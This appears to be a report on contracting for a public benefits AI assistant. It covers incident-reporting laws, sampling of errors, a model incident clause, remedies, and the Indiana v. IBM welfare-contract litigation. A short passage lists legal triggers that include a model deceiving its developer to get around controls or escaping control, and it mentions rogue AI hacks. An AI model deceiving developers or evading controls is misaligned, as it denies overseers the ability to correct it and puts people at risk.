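| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death, or serious harm of certain kinds | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
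| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Status in early December 2026 | Formally applies, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

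The two American laws cover frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An integrator that only configures such a model has no duty to report under either law. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

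The trigger is extremely narrow. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk
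- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm

An ordinary chatbot error would not count as a catastrophic risk under either law. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specific way, such as by helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Even if each of the benefits assistant's 1.2 million answers a year cost someone $600, the total loss would be $720 million, which is below the damage threshold.

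SB 53 did not even cover a hack involving OpenAI, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Stricter rules for frontier models might give California more warning of dangerous behaviour, but they are unlikely to cover wrong answers about food assistance.

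An agency may not learn of incidents that developers report. New York's bill exempts the reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. Officials may share them with other government bodies but do not have to, and the first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due in 2028. An agency that wants to know about faults in a model it uses should therefore require the vendor to report them directly to the agency.

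The EU's reporting duty is broader, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including most of those that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Public authorities' high-risk systems already in use when the rules start may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

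Even after those dates, a wrong answer from a European agency's assistant would have to meet several conditions before the vendor had to report it. The system must be high-risk under the AI Act, which includes systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules probably doesn't qualify, but one that tells a named applicant whether she is eligible comes closer. The error must also lead to serious harm, directly or indirectly. The Commission's draft guidance gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but providers have to report only serious incidents. For violations of fundamental rights, the guidance limits the reporting duty to significant interference "on a large scale". Misinforming one student would not meet that threshold, but wrongly turning away every applicant of one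 ethnicity might.

That guidance interprets the law in a way that could still change. The Commission published it for comment in September 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 August, and later listed guidance on serious incidents among its tasks for 2026.

### What medical-device reporting can teach

Medical-device regulators have dealt for decades with a similar problem, which is that hospitals see devices fail but manufacturers know how they work. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of receiving information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. It falls to five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm.

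The rule on malfunctions would be useful in an AI contract because the agency often cannot tell whether anyone relied on a wrong answer. The student may have ignored the answer or given up her application because of it. A duty to report only proven harm would miss most cases like hers.

Hospitals must also report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Congress added these duties in 1990, after GAO found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. The figure predates the hospitals' legal duty, so it is poor evidence of today's reporting rate, but it is a good reason not to assume that the people who see failures will report them.

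Agencies can encourage reports by making them less risky for the reporter. Under the FDA's rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. A vendor that fears every report will cost it money has a reason to classify faults as minor. Deloitte had a reason to do so when its agreement required it to report only a "Significant Event". SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, but an integrator's staff may need similar protection in the contract.

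A report also has to lead to action. European device manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain problems that are not individually serious. They also send the device's users a safety notice when they take corrective action over a safety problem. The benefits agency similarly needs its vendor to look for patterns among small errors and to warn it when another customer finds a fault.

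### Why more reports can be good news

The FDA warns that its public database of device reports cannot show how often devices fail. Many problems go unreported, and the database does not record how many times people used each device. The benefits agency can easily account for usage because it knows how many answers the assistant gives. If reports rise from 50 to 80 a month while answers rise from 100,000 to 200,000, the rate of reports falls from 5 to 4 per 10,000 answers.

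Unreported errors are harder to deal with. The number of confirmed reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that someone notices and reports. Suppose the agency adds a report button in June and trains caseworkers to use it:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Severe errors | 500 | 400 |
| Share reported | 2% | 10% |
| Confirmed reports | 10 | 40 |
| Confirmed reports per 10,000 answers | 1 | 4 |

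Reports have quadrupled although the assistant has improved. If an official penalised the vendor for the increase, they would be punishing better detection, and the vendor might make the reporting button harder to find.

The agency cannot observe the second row directly, but it can estimate it from its random samples. Suppose graders find 12 severe errors in 2,400 sampled answers over six months. That is 0.5%, or about 500 severe errors a month. If people report ten a month, the agency hears about roughly 2% of them. The sample contains so few errors that the true share could be from about 1% to 4%, but either way most severe errors go unreported. The agency should therefore use the samples to judge the vendor's accuracy and the reports to find particular faults and the people they affected.

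### The vendor may not be able to see the error

Data-protection terms can prevent the vendor from reading the conversations in which errors occur. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the "eyes off" requirements in GSA's June draft. The system would have to process government data without human review, and technical controls would stop the contractor's staff from viewing it.

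Such terms protect applicants' privacy, but the vendor's staff could see that the assistant answered a question in three seconds without seeing that the answer was wrong. The Coalition for Government Procurement told GSA that a similar requirement in the March draft would leave contractors "largely blind" to how their services perform, and that support staff cannot easily solve a user's problem without examining the conversation. The coalition wants looser rules, but its description of the problem is accurate.

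The agency does not have to choose between privacy and repair, because it can read the conversations itself. Under the audit clause, it receives a daily copy of the logs. It can then handle a report in four steps:

1. The applicant presses a button beside the reply, or tells a caseworker, who records the conversation's reference number.
2. A caseworker reads the logged conversation, checks the answer against the manual and assigns one of the contract's error classes.
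3. Agency staff write a new question with the same problem but different personal facts. They ask it 20 times and count the wrong answers.
4. The agency sends the vendor the new question, the error class, the number of wrong answers and the versions of the components that produced the original reply.

Staff can change the personal details in a question before sharing it with the vendor, so that the vendor can investigate the fault without learning who the applicant is. For example, a student with two children and a job at a named shop might become a student with one child and a job at a library. If the error disappears when staff change the details, the agency can give a named engineer access to the original conversation and record that access.

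The vendor and the agency need to use the same error classes. Otherwise the vendor could record "unsatisfactory tone" for a reply that the agency counts as a severe error, and their monthly totals would not match. A thumbs-down button would not give enough information to classify an error, because applicants could press it when an answer was wrong, slow, or correct but unwelcome. The form should ask the applicant what seems to be wrong, but the caseworker should decide the class.

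Many applicants will never press the button, because they believe the answer. The agency should also collect reports of errors from caseworkers, telephone staff, appeals and local advice groups. A student who arrives at an appointment saying "the website told me I can't get this" has made a report, though she may not realize it.

### A model incident clause

The benefits agency could use three tiers. The deadlines and thresholds are invented:

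| Tier | What it covers | First notice | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A reply that could endanger someone's health or safety, or a fault that causes the same severe error in three or more conversations | 24 hours | Five working days |
| Severe | Any other severe error | Three working days | 15 working days |
| Ordinary | Any other error, or an unnecessary referral | Monthly report | Only if the agency asks |

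The clause could then read:

> 1. An incident is an error or unnecessary referral in a reply to the public, or a fault likely to cause one. It counts even if nobody relied on the reply and even if the Assistant meets its accuracy limits. Separate terms cover security breaches and other breaches of contract.
> 2. The party that discovers an incident shall notify the other within the time stated for its tier. A party discovers an incident when one of its employees, or one of its subcontractor's, first has information that reasonably suggests an incident. The first notice may be incomplete.
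> 3. The Agency shall let users report any reply and shall review each report within two working days. For each severe error it confirms, it shall give the Contractor the error class, the component versions and a test question without personal details.
> 4. The Contractor shall report incidents it finds through its own tests and monitoring. If it learns that another customer has found a fault in a component the Assistant also uses, it shall notify the Agency within the time stated for the tier the fault would have in the Assistant. It need not name the customer.
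> 5. The Contractor may repair a fault as soon as it has saved the faulty configuration and all related logs.
> 6. The Agency shall search its logs for other replies affected by a severe or urgent incident, and the Contractor shall help it identify them within five working days. The Agency shall contact the people affected where it can, and correct their cases where the law allows.
> 7. Each month the parties shall agree on the number of answers and the number of confirmed errors in each class per 10,000 answers. They shall list separately the errors found by users, by staff, by the Contractor and in random samples.
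> 8. A report is not an admission of breach, and the number of reports shall not reduce payment. Reporting an incident late or concealing it is a breach. The Contractor shall not punish an employee for reporting an incident to the Agency.

The deadlines matter because an assistant repeats its mistakes. California and the EU usually allow 15 days to report a fault. If a fault misinforms 20 students a day, it would misinform 300 in that time, compared with 60 if the vendor reported it after 72 hours and 20 if it did so after 24. The agency can suspend answers on that topic as soon as it receives notice, without waiting for the vendor to find the cause.

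Under clause 2, the clock starts before anyone has confirmed the fault. New York's law similarly starts its 72 hours when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the clock started only at confirmation, a vendor could delay its report by delaying its investigation. Even when the clock starts at discovery, a vendor benefits from not looking for faults, so the agency still needs its own samples. The monthly record should also list when each fault began, when someone discovered it and when the other party was told. The EU's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) calls for similar dates and lets providers send an initial report before the final one.

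Clause 5 adapts another EU rule, which bars a provider from altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities. With a benefits assistant, waiting to make a fix could leave applicants with wrong answers for longer. Saving a copy of the configuration lets the vendor fix the fault at once and still preserve the evidence.

Vendors may object most to clause 4, because they owe other customers confidentiality and two agencies' assistants may use different manuals. But many faults are in shared parts. Suppose an agency in another state finds that the integrator's search component prefers old documents to new ones. Both states' assistants could then quote outdated limits, even if their rules differ. The integrator can describe that fault without revealing the other agency's name or data. If the fault is in the developer's model, the integrator can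 pass on only what it learns, so it should at least subscribe to the developer's notices.

The work is manageable if most reports concern minor errors. Reviewing 200 reports a month at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. Finding the other people affected by a fault could take longer than reviewing the report itself. Suppose the fault that misinformed 20 students a day lasted 12 days. The logs might contain 240 replies that used the same outdated passage, and checking them at five minutes each would take a caseworker 20 hours.

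Contacting those students is harder, because many people use a public website without giving a name. The assistant could offer to save a conversation to an application or email a copy, so the agency could reach those who accept. For the rest, the agency can post a correction on the website and ask colleges and advice groups to pass it on. Some of the 240 students will probably never hear that the answer was wrong.

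## What can an agency do when a vendor misses the standard?

Suppose the benefits assistant passed its acceptance test in January, but by June it makes severe errors in 2% of its replies, twice the contract's limit. The agency can choose among several remedies. In general, the harsher the remedy, the more the agency has to prove:

| Remedy | What the agency must show | Evidence for the assistant |
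|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The delivery fails the contract's test | 21 or more severe errors in the 3,000-question acceptance test |
| Repair at the vendor's cost | The service does not meet the contract | Error counts, with examples of the questions that failed |
| Withheld payment or a lower price | The fault remains, and the service is worth less | A failed retest |
| Service credit | A measure missed its target | The count in one monthly sample |
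| Damages fixed in advance | A breach, and a sum that was a reasonable estimate of the loss | A second sample that confirms the first |
| Suspension | Nothing under GSA's clause; otherwise, whatever the contract requires | A single confirmed severe error |
| Termination for cause | A serious breach that the vendor has not corrected | Confirmed failures, then a failed retest |
| Liability for false statements | A false statement that mattered to payment, and a vendor that knew or recklessly ignored the truth | Samples to show that it was false, and the vendor's own records to show what it knew |

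An agency needs less evidence to reject the assistant before acceptance than to prove a breach afterward. Before acceptance, the vendor has to show that the true rate of severe errors is no more than 1%, so 21 severe errors in 3,000 replies justify rejection even though that is a rate of only 0.7%. After acceptance, the agency has to show that the true rate is above 1%, and it would need 40 severe errors in 3,000 replies to do so with 95% confidence. A count between 21 and 39 proves neither side's case. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, so a judge might accept a lower count. The agency can avoid that dispute by writing the count that triggers each remedy into the contract.

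### Repair, money and termination

*Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2007), an older text of the standard clause, says the government may seek a fair price reduction if a free repair or a free repeat of the service fails or is impossible. A vendor can't take back a wrong answer that a student has already read, so the agency's contract should define repair as correcting the fault, passing a retest on new questions and helping to find the people affected.

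An agency can withhold money more easily than it can recover it. Deloitte refunded part of its fee after admitting its errors, but a vendor that disputes the error rate may refuse to give a refund. The benefits agency could hold back part of each month's fee until caseworkers finish grading that month's sample.

A service credit is a discount on the next bill when the vendor misses a target. Credits are easy to claim, but vendors' contracts often make them the customer's only remedy, and the agency should strike out that clause. The contract can also set liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance to avoid a dispute about losses. US courts generally enforce the sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish.

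Before terminating a commercial contract for cause, federal officials must send the vendor a notice to correct the problem, unless the problem is late delivery. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), a second notice must then give the reasons, the remedies the government will seek (or a date for announcing them) and the vendor's right to appeal. Officials also report the termination to a federal database on contractors' performance and integrity, and the vendor can lose other work as a result.

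A good month is weak evidence that the vendor has corrected the fault. If the true rate of severe errors is still 2%, a sample of 400 replies will stay below the alarm level of nine errors 59% of the time. The agency should require the assistant to pass the full 3,000-question test again.

The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, without proving a breach, and negotiate a settlement for what it owes. For a small contract, this may cost less than disputing whether the error rate was 1% or 2%.

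A vendor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid risks much more, because the False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The act can also apply to a state's assistant, because the federal government pays part of the cost of running SNAP. Suppose the vendor's own test found 150 errors in 3,000 replies, but it reported 60 to obtain payment. The agency's samples could show that the report was wrong, but only the vendor's records would show that the vendor knew. An honest disagreement about how to calculate accuracy, like the one over New York City's chatbot, is not fraud, so the contract has to define the calculation.

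### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana spent almost ten years in court over whether IBM had failed badly enough to justify terminating its contract. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise what Governor Mitch Daniels called "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or through call centres instead of meeting a caseworker. IBM and its partner firms introduced the new system in 59 of the state's 92 counties, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016).

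Calls went unanswered and decisions came late from the start. A recession and severe floods then increased the number of applications, and the state added $178 million of work. In March 2009 officials sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that 21 of them matched no measure in the contract and that six related to standards not yet in force, according to the Court of Appeals' opinion in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Vaidik, 2014). In July the two sides agreed on a plan to correct the problems, but in September the official in charge said that applications were still taking too long. Indiana, which had paid about $437 million, announced in October that it was terminating the contract for cause.

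IBM's performance looked much better than this when measured by its key performance indicators. It consistently met 19 of 24, including those for system availability, document scanning and delivering performance reports. It missed those for abandoned calls and timely decisions, according to JD Supra. The state estimated that at least 80,000 of a million applications were late during the 12 months measured. IBM owed between $500 and $5,000 for each missed indicator. The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract* reports that the state was paying IBM roughly $10 million a month, so even a $5,000 charge was about 0.05% of a month's payment.

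Each side sued the other in May 2010, and the result changed more than once:

| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | No material breach; Indiana owes IBM about $62.7 million, including interest |
| 2014 | Court of Appeals | Material breach, but IBM keeps $49.5 million in fees |
| 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court | Material breach, judged by the contract's own definition |
| 2017 | Trial court | IBM owes Indiana $78.2 million after deductions |
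| 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | Upholds the $78.2 million |

A breach is material if it is serious enough to let the other side end the contract. The first trial judge wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case," according to Law360 (2012). In deciding whether IBM's breach was material, he weighed its failures against the benefits to the state, such as less fraud and a paperless system. He also treated IBM's payments for missed indicators as an acceptable substitute for meeting them.

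The Supreme Court rejected both parts of that reasoning. The contract let Indiana terminate for a series of breaches that were together "material when considering this Agreement as a whole", and the court held that a contract's own definition of material breach overrides the general legal test. That definition did not call for weighing failures against benefits. The contract also stated that payments for missed indicators did not limit the state's right to terminate.

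One of the contract's eight standards was the state's satisfaction. Indiana needed a good reason to claim it was dissatisfied, and IBM's witnesses admitted that the state had one. IBM could not blame the recession or the floods, because it had not used the contract's procedures for requesting changes or giving notice of a disaster.

The trial court later set Indiana's damages at $128 million, with $125 million for direct losses and $3 million for indirect ones, the most the contract allowed for each (David, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, 2019). The court then deducted what Indiana owed IBM. Most of that was $40 million for taking over IBM's subcontracts and $9.5 million for equipment. The contract obliged the state to pay both even though IBM had breached it. Indiana's net award was about 18% of what it had paid IBM. A revised opinion in October 2019 left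 the award in place and settled a dispute about interest (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State*, 2019).

### Good indicators, bad service

A review of *Automating Inequality* quotes its author, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, as writing that response time in the call centres was a key performance indicator but the accuracy of decisions was not. According to the court opinions, the contract did have strict accuracy measures, but they would apply only once the new system was running in the whole state, which never happened. The benefits agency should make its accuracy limits apply from the first day the public can use the assistant.

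Measuring speed can also make a service worse. *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes how staff in Indiana cleared backlogs by ending people's benefits for "failure to cooperate". A nun lost hers because she missed a telephone interview while playing the church organ. The state paid for any appeal hearings, so IBM did not bear that cost when a quick decision was wrong. Eubanks opposes this kind of automation, but federal officials also found that Indiana was wrongly removing people from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

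The benefits assistant could fail in the same way. Its vendor might meet targets for availability, response time, monthly reports and unnecessary referrals while severe errors doubled. If the contract gave all five measures equal weight, the vendor could claim a score of 80%. The agency should state in the contract that exceeding the severe-error limit is a material breach, even if the vendor meets every other target. Indiana's case suggests that a court would respect that definition, although courts in other states don't have to follow the ruling.

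### Whose terms apply?

AI vendors' standard terms usually disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate. They also tend to exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the benefits agency pays for its $400,000 order in equal monthly installments over a year. If the assistant causes serious harm after three months, such a cap would limit the agency's claim to $100,000.

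Federal agencies must buy commercial software under the licences that vendors customarily offer the public, provided those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Officials can use that last condition to negotiate. They may also adapt most of the government's standard commercial terms to match market practice, but not the paragraphs that implement statutes, such as those on disputes, payment and unauthorised obligations. The last of these protects the government from terms such as one requiring it to cover the vendor's legal losses without limit.

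None of the protected paragraphs covers inspection or warranties, so officials have to negotiate remedies for wrong answers. The standard clause has long excluded vendor liability for indirect losses from defects in accepted items, so an agency that wants compensation for those losses needs an express warranty that covers them.

A contract's order of precedence decides which document prevails when two conflict. In GSA's commercial terms, the schedule describing the goods or services ranks first, above the vendor's own agreement, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). An agency ordering through GSA should therefore put its error limits in that schedule, because limits in a separate attachment may rank below the vendor's disclaimer.

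The vendors' association also points out that an integrator may owe the government more than its suppliers owe the integrator. Suppose the integrator paid the model's developer $50,000 last year, and the developer's terms cap its liability at that amount. If a fault in the model costs the agency $200,000, the integrator can recover at most a quarter of that from the developer. The association wanted GSA to excuse contractors if a developer refuses to cooperate. Such an excuse would be reasonable for a duty to hand over the developer's records, but not for the accuracy of the whole assistant, because the integrator can choose another model.

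Remedies set as a percentage of the price are almost worthless when the price is close to zero. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google soon offered its Gemini tools for 47 cents. A 10% credit on a $1 contract is worth ten cents, and a cap equal to a year's fees would limit the vendor's liability to $1. The agency would still pay about $25,000 for caseworkers to grade a full acceptance test.

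Some of these introductory prices were expiring by August 2026, and USAi is no longer free. Will reports that more than 230 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a July letter arguing that open models help users avoid dependence on a single provider. An agency that accepts a one-dollar offer should agree on the renewal price in advance and set any damages or liability cap in dollars, not as a share of the fee. If the vendor refuses, the agency can treat the year as a trial and keep the tool out of work where errors would have serious consequences.

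### When does a penalty change a vendor's behaviour?

A penalty gives a vendor a financial reason to comply only if:

size of penalty × chance of detection > what the vendor saves by not complying

In the earlier example, cutting severe errors from 2% to 1% cost $20,000 a month. Suppose the vendor agreed to the 1% limit but could save that money by leaving the rate at 2%. The agency pays the vendor about $33,000 a month and takes a 10% credit whenever two samples of 400 replies both contain at least nine severe errors. At a 2% error rate, each sample has a 41% chance of reaching nine, so both will about 17% of the time. The expected penalty is $3,300 × 0.17, or about $560 a month, which is far less than the $20,000 the vendor saves by ignoring the limit.

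The agency would need a penalty of about $120,000 to change that, or a smaller one if it detected more failures. Suppose that after a first alarm it grades 1,500 more replies and confirms a breach if at least 23 contain severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is 2%, the second sample will confirm the breach 92% of the time, which raises the overall chance of detection to about 38%. The penalty then has to exceed about $53,000. The extra grading costs $12,500, but only in months with an alarm.

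The agency must base damages fixed in advance on a reasonable estimate of the loss. At $60 per severe error, the extra 1,000 errors a month cost applicants $60,000. With a penalty of that size, the vendor would pay about $23,000 on average, slightly more than it saves. But applicants bear that loss, and a court might count only the agency's own costs, such as reviewing logs and correcting cases.

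If the agency could only withhold the month's fee, the expected penalty would be about $12,500, which is too little. The risk of losing the contract can make up the difference. If termination would also cost the vendor $80,000 in future profit, the expected penalty rises to about $43,000. But the vendor has to believe that officials will act. If it expects them to act only half the time, the expected penalty falls to about $21,000, barely above the savings. CMS weakened its position in this way when it dropped its threat to CGI Federal's fee after a day.

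The benefits agency could turn these calculations into a remedies clause:

A contract could set out what happens when the vendor misses the standard. For example, if a monthly sample of 400 replies contains nine or more severe errors, the agency may suspend the assistant on the affected topics and must grade 1,500 further replies. If 23 or more of those 1,500 replies contain severe errors, the vendor is in breach and must correct the fault at its own cost, receive no fee for that month and pay the damages stated in the contract. If the assistant does not pass a full acceptance test within 30 days of a breach, or a second breach occurs within 12 months, the vendor is in material breach, whatever its performance on other measures. Credits and fixed damages do not limit the agency's right to suspend or terminate, and no fee is due for a service while the agency suspends it. The vendor's total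 liability is capped at a dollar amount stated in the contract, except in cases of fraud.

### Do strict terms drive vendors away?

Justice Geoffrey Slaughter, who dissented in part from the 2019 ruling on IBM, warned that vendors might stop dealing with Indiana or add a "risk premium" to their prices. He was concerned that IBM had to pay for a more expensive system than it had agreed to build. This concern applies more to unpredictable liability than to strict standards. A contract that sets a fixed error limit and caps what the vendor can owe makes the vendor's risk much easier to predict.

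AI firms gave similar warnings about GSA's draft clause in 2026. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, and Will reports that companies said they might seek government work outside GSA's contracts. PSC argued that compliance costs could fall disproportionately on small businesses and asked GSA to phase in the rules. These predictions are plausible, especially for small firms, but they come from interested parties and do not measure how many bids agencies would lose or how much prices would rise.

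An agency can get better evidence by asking each bidder for two prices, one with the strict remedies and one without. A good vendor should not need to charge much for remedies based on reliable samples. Under the clause above, an assistant with a severe-error rate of exactly 1% has about a 0.07% chance of a confirmed breach in any month. With damages of $60,000, the expected cost is about $40 a month, and for an assistant with a 0.5% rate it is close to zero. If a bidder asks for $10,000 more a month, it probably doubts its own error rate or the fairness of the grading. A paid trial before bids are due would help address both doubts.

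**Tiered duties** reduce the burden on small vendors. An agency could require the full set of samples and damages for an assistant that advises the public, but only repair and a right to cancel for a tool that suggests titles for internal memos. The tier should depend on the harm an error could cause, not on the vendor's size, because a wrong answer from a small firm harms an applicant just as much.

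**Pooled purchasing** gives agencies more bargaining power. A developer may refuse to change its terms for a $400,000 order but negotiate over one worth $40 million. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts, so that contractors would not have to negotiate separately. Shared terms would work well for notice periods and data protection, but each agency would still need its own accuracy limits. A shared list could also leave many agencies dependent on the same few developers.

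### Leaving with the data

An agency's threat to leave is more credible when switching vendors costs less. Suppose switching would cost $100,000 and the contract has a year left. On cost alone, the agency would stay with a vendor that wasted up to about $8,300 a month. If portable data cut the switching cost to $30,000, the agency would leave once the waste exceeded $2,500 a month.

GSA's June draft required vendors to let the government export its data in open or standard formats, with the information needed to use it elsewhere. It also barred extra charges that would materially hinder the transfer. The vendors' association objected that this could force firms to build special export tools for free and reveal how their products work. As a fair compromise, an agency can accept the vendor's ordinary export tool if it produces usable files, and agree on a price for anything more before signing.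 For the benefits assistant, the export should include conversation logs, the agency's documents and their search labels, and any instructions written for the agency.

The contract should also require the vendor to keep the old assistant running at the current price for up to 90 days while a replacement goes through its acceptance test. It should list every payment due when the contract ends, so that the agency does not discover a charge like Indiana's $40 million for subcontracts after it has decided to leave. Once a year, staff should load an export into another system and ask it 50 questions. If the files do not work, the vendor has more reason to fix them while it still hopes for a renewal.
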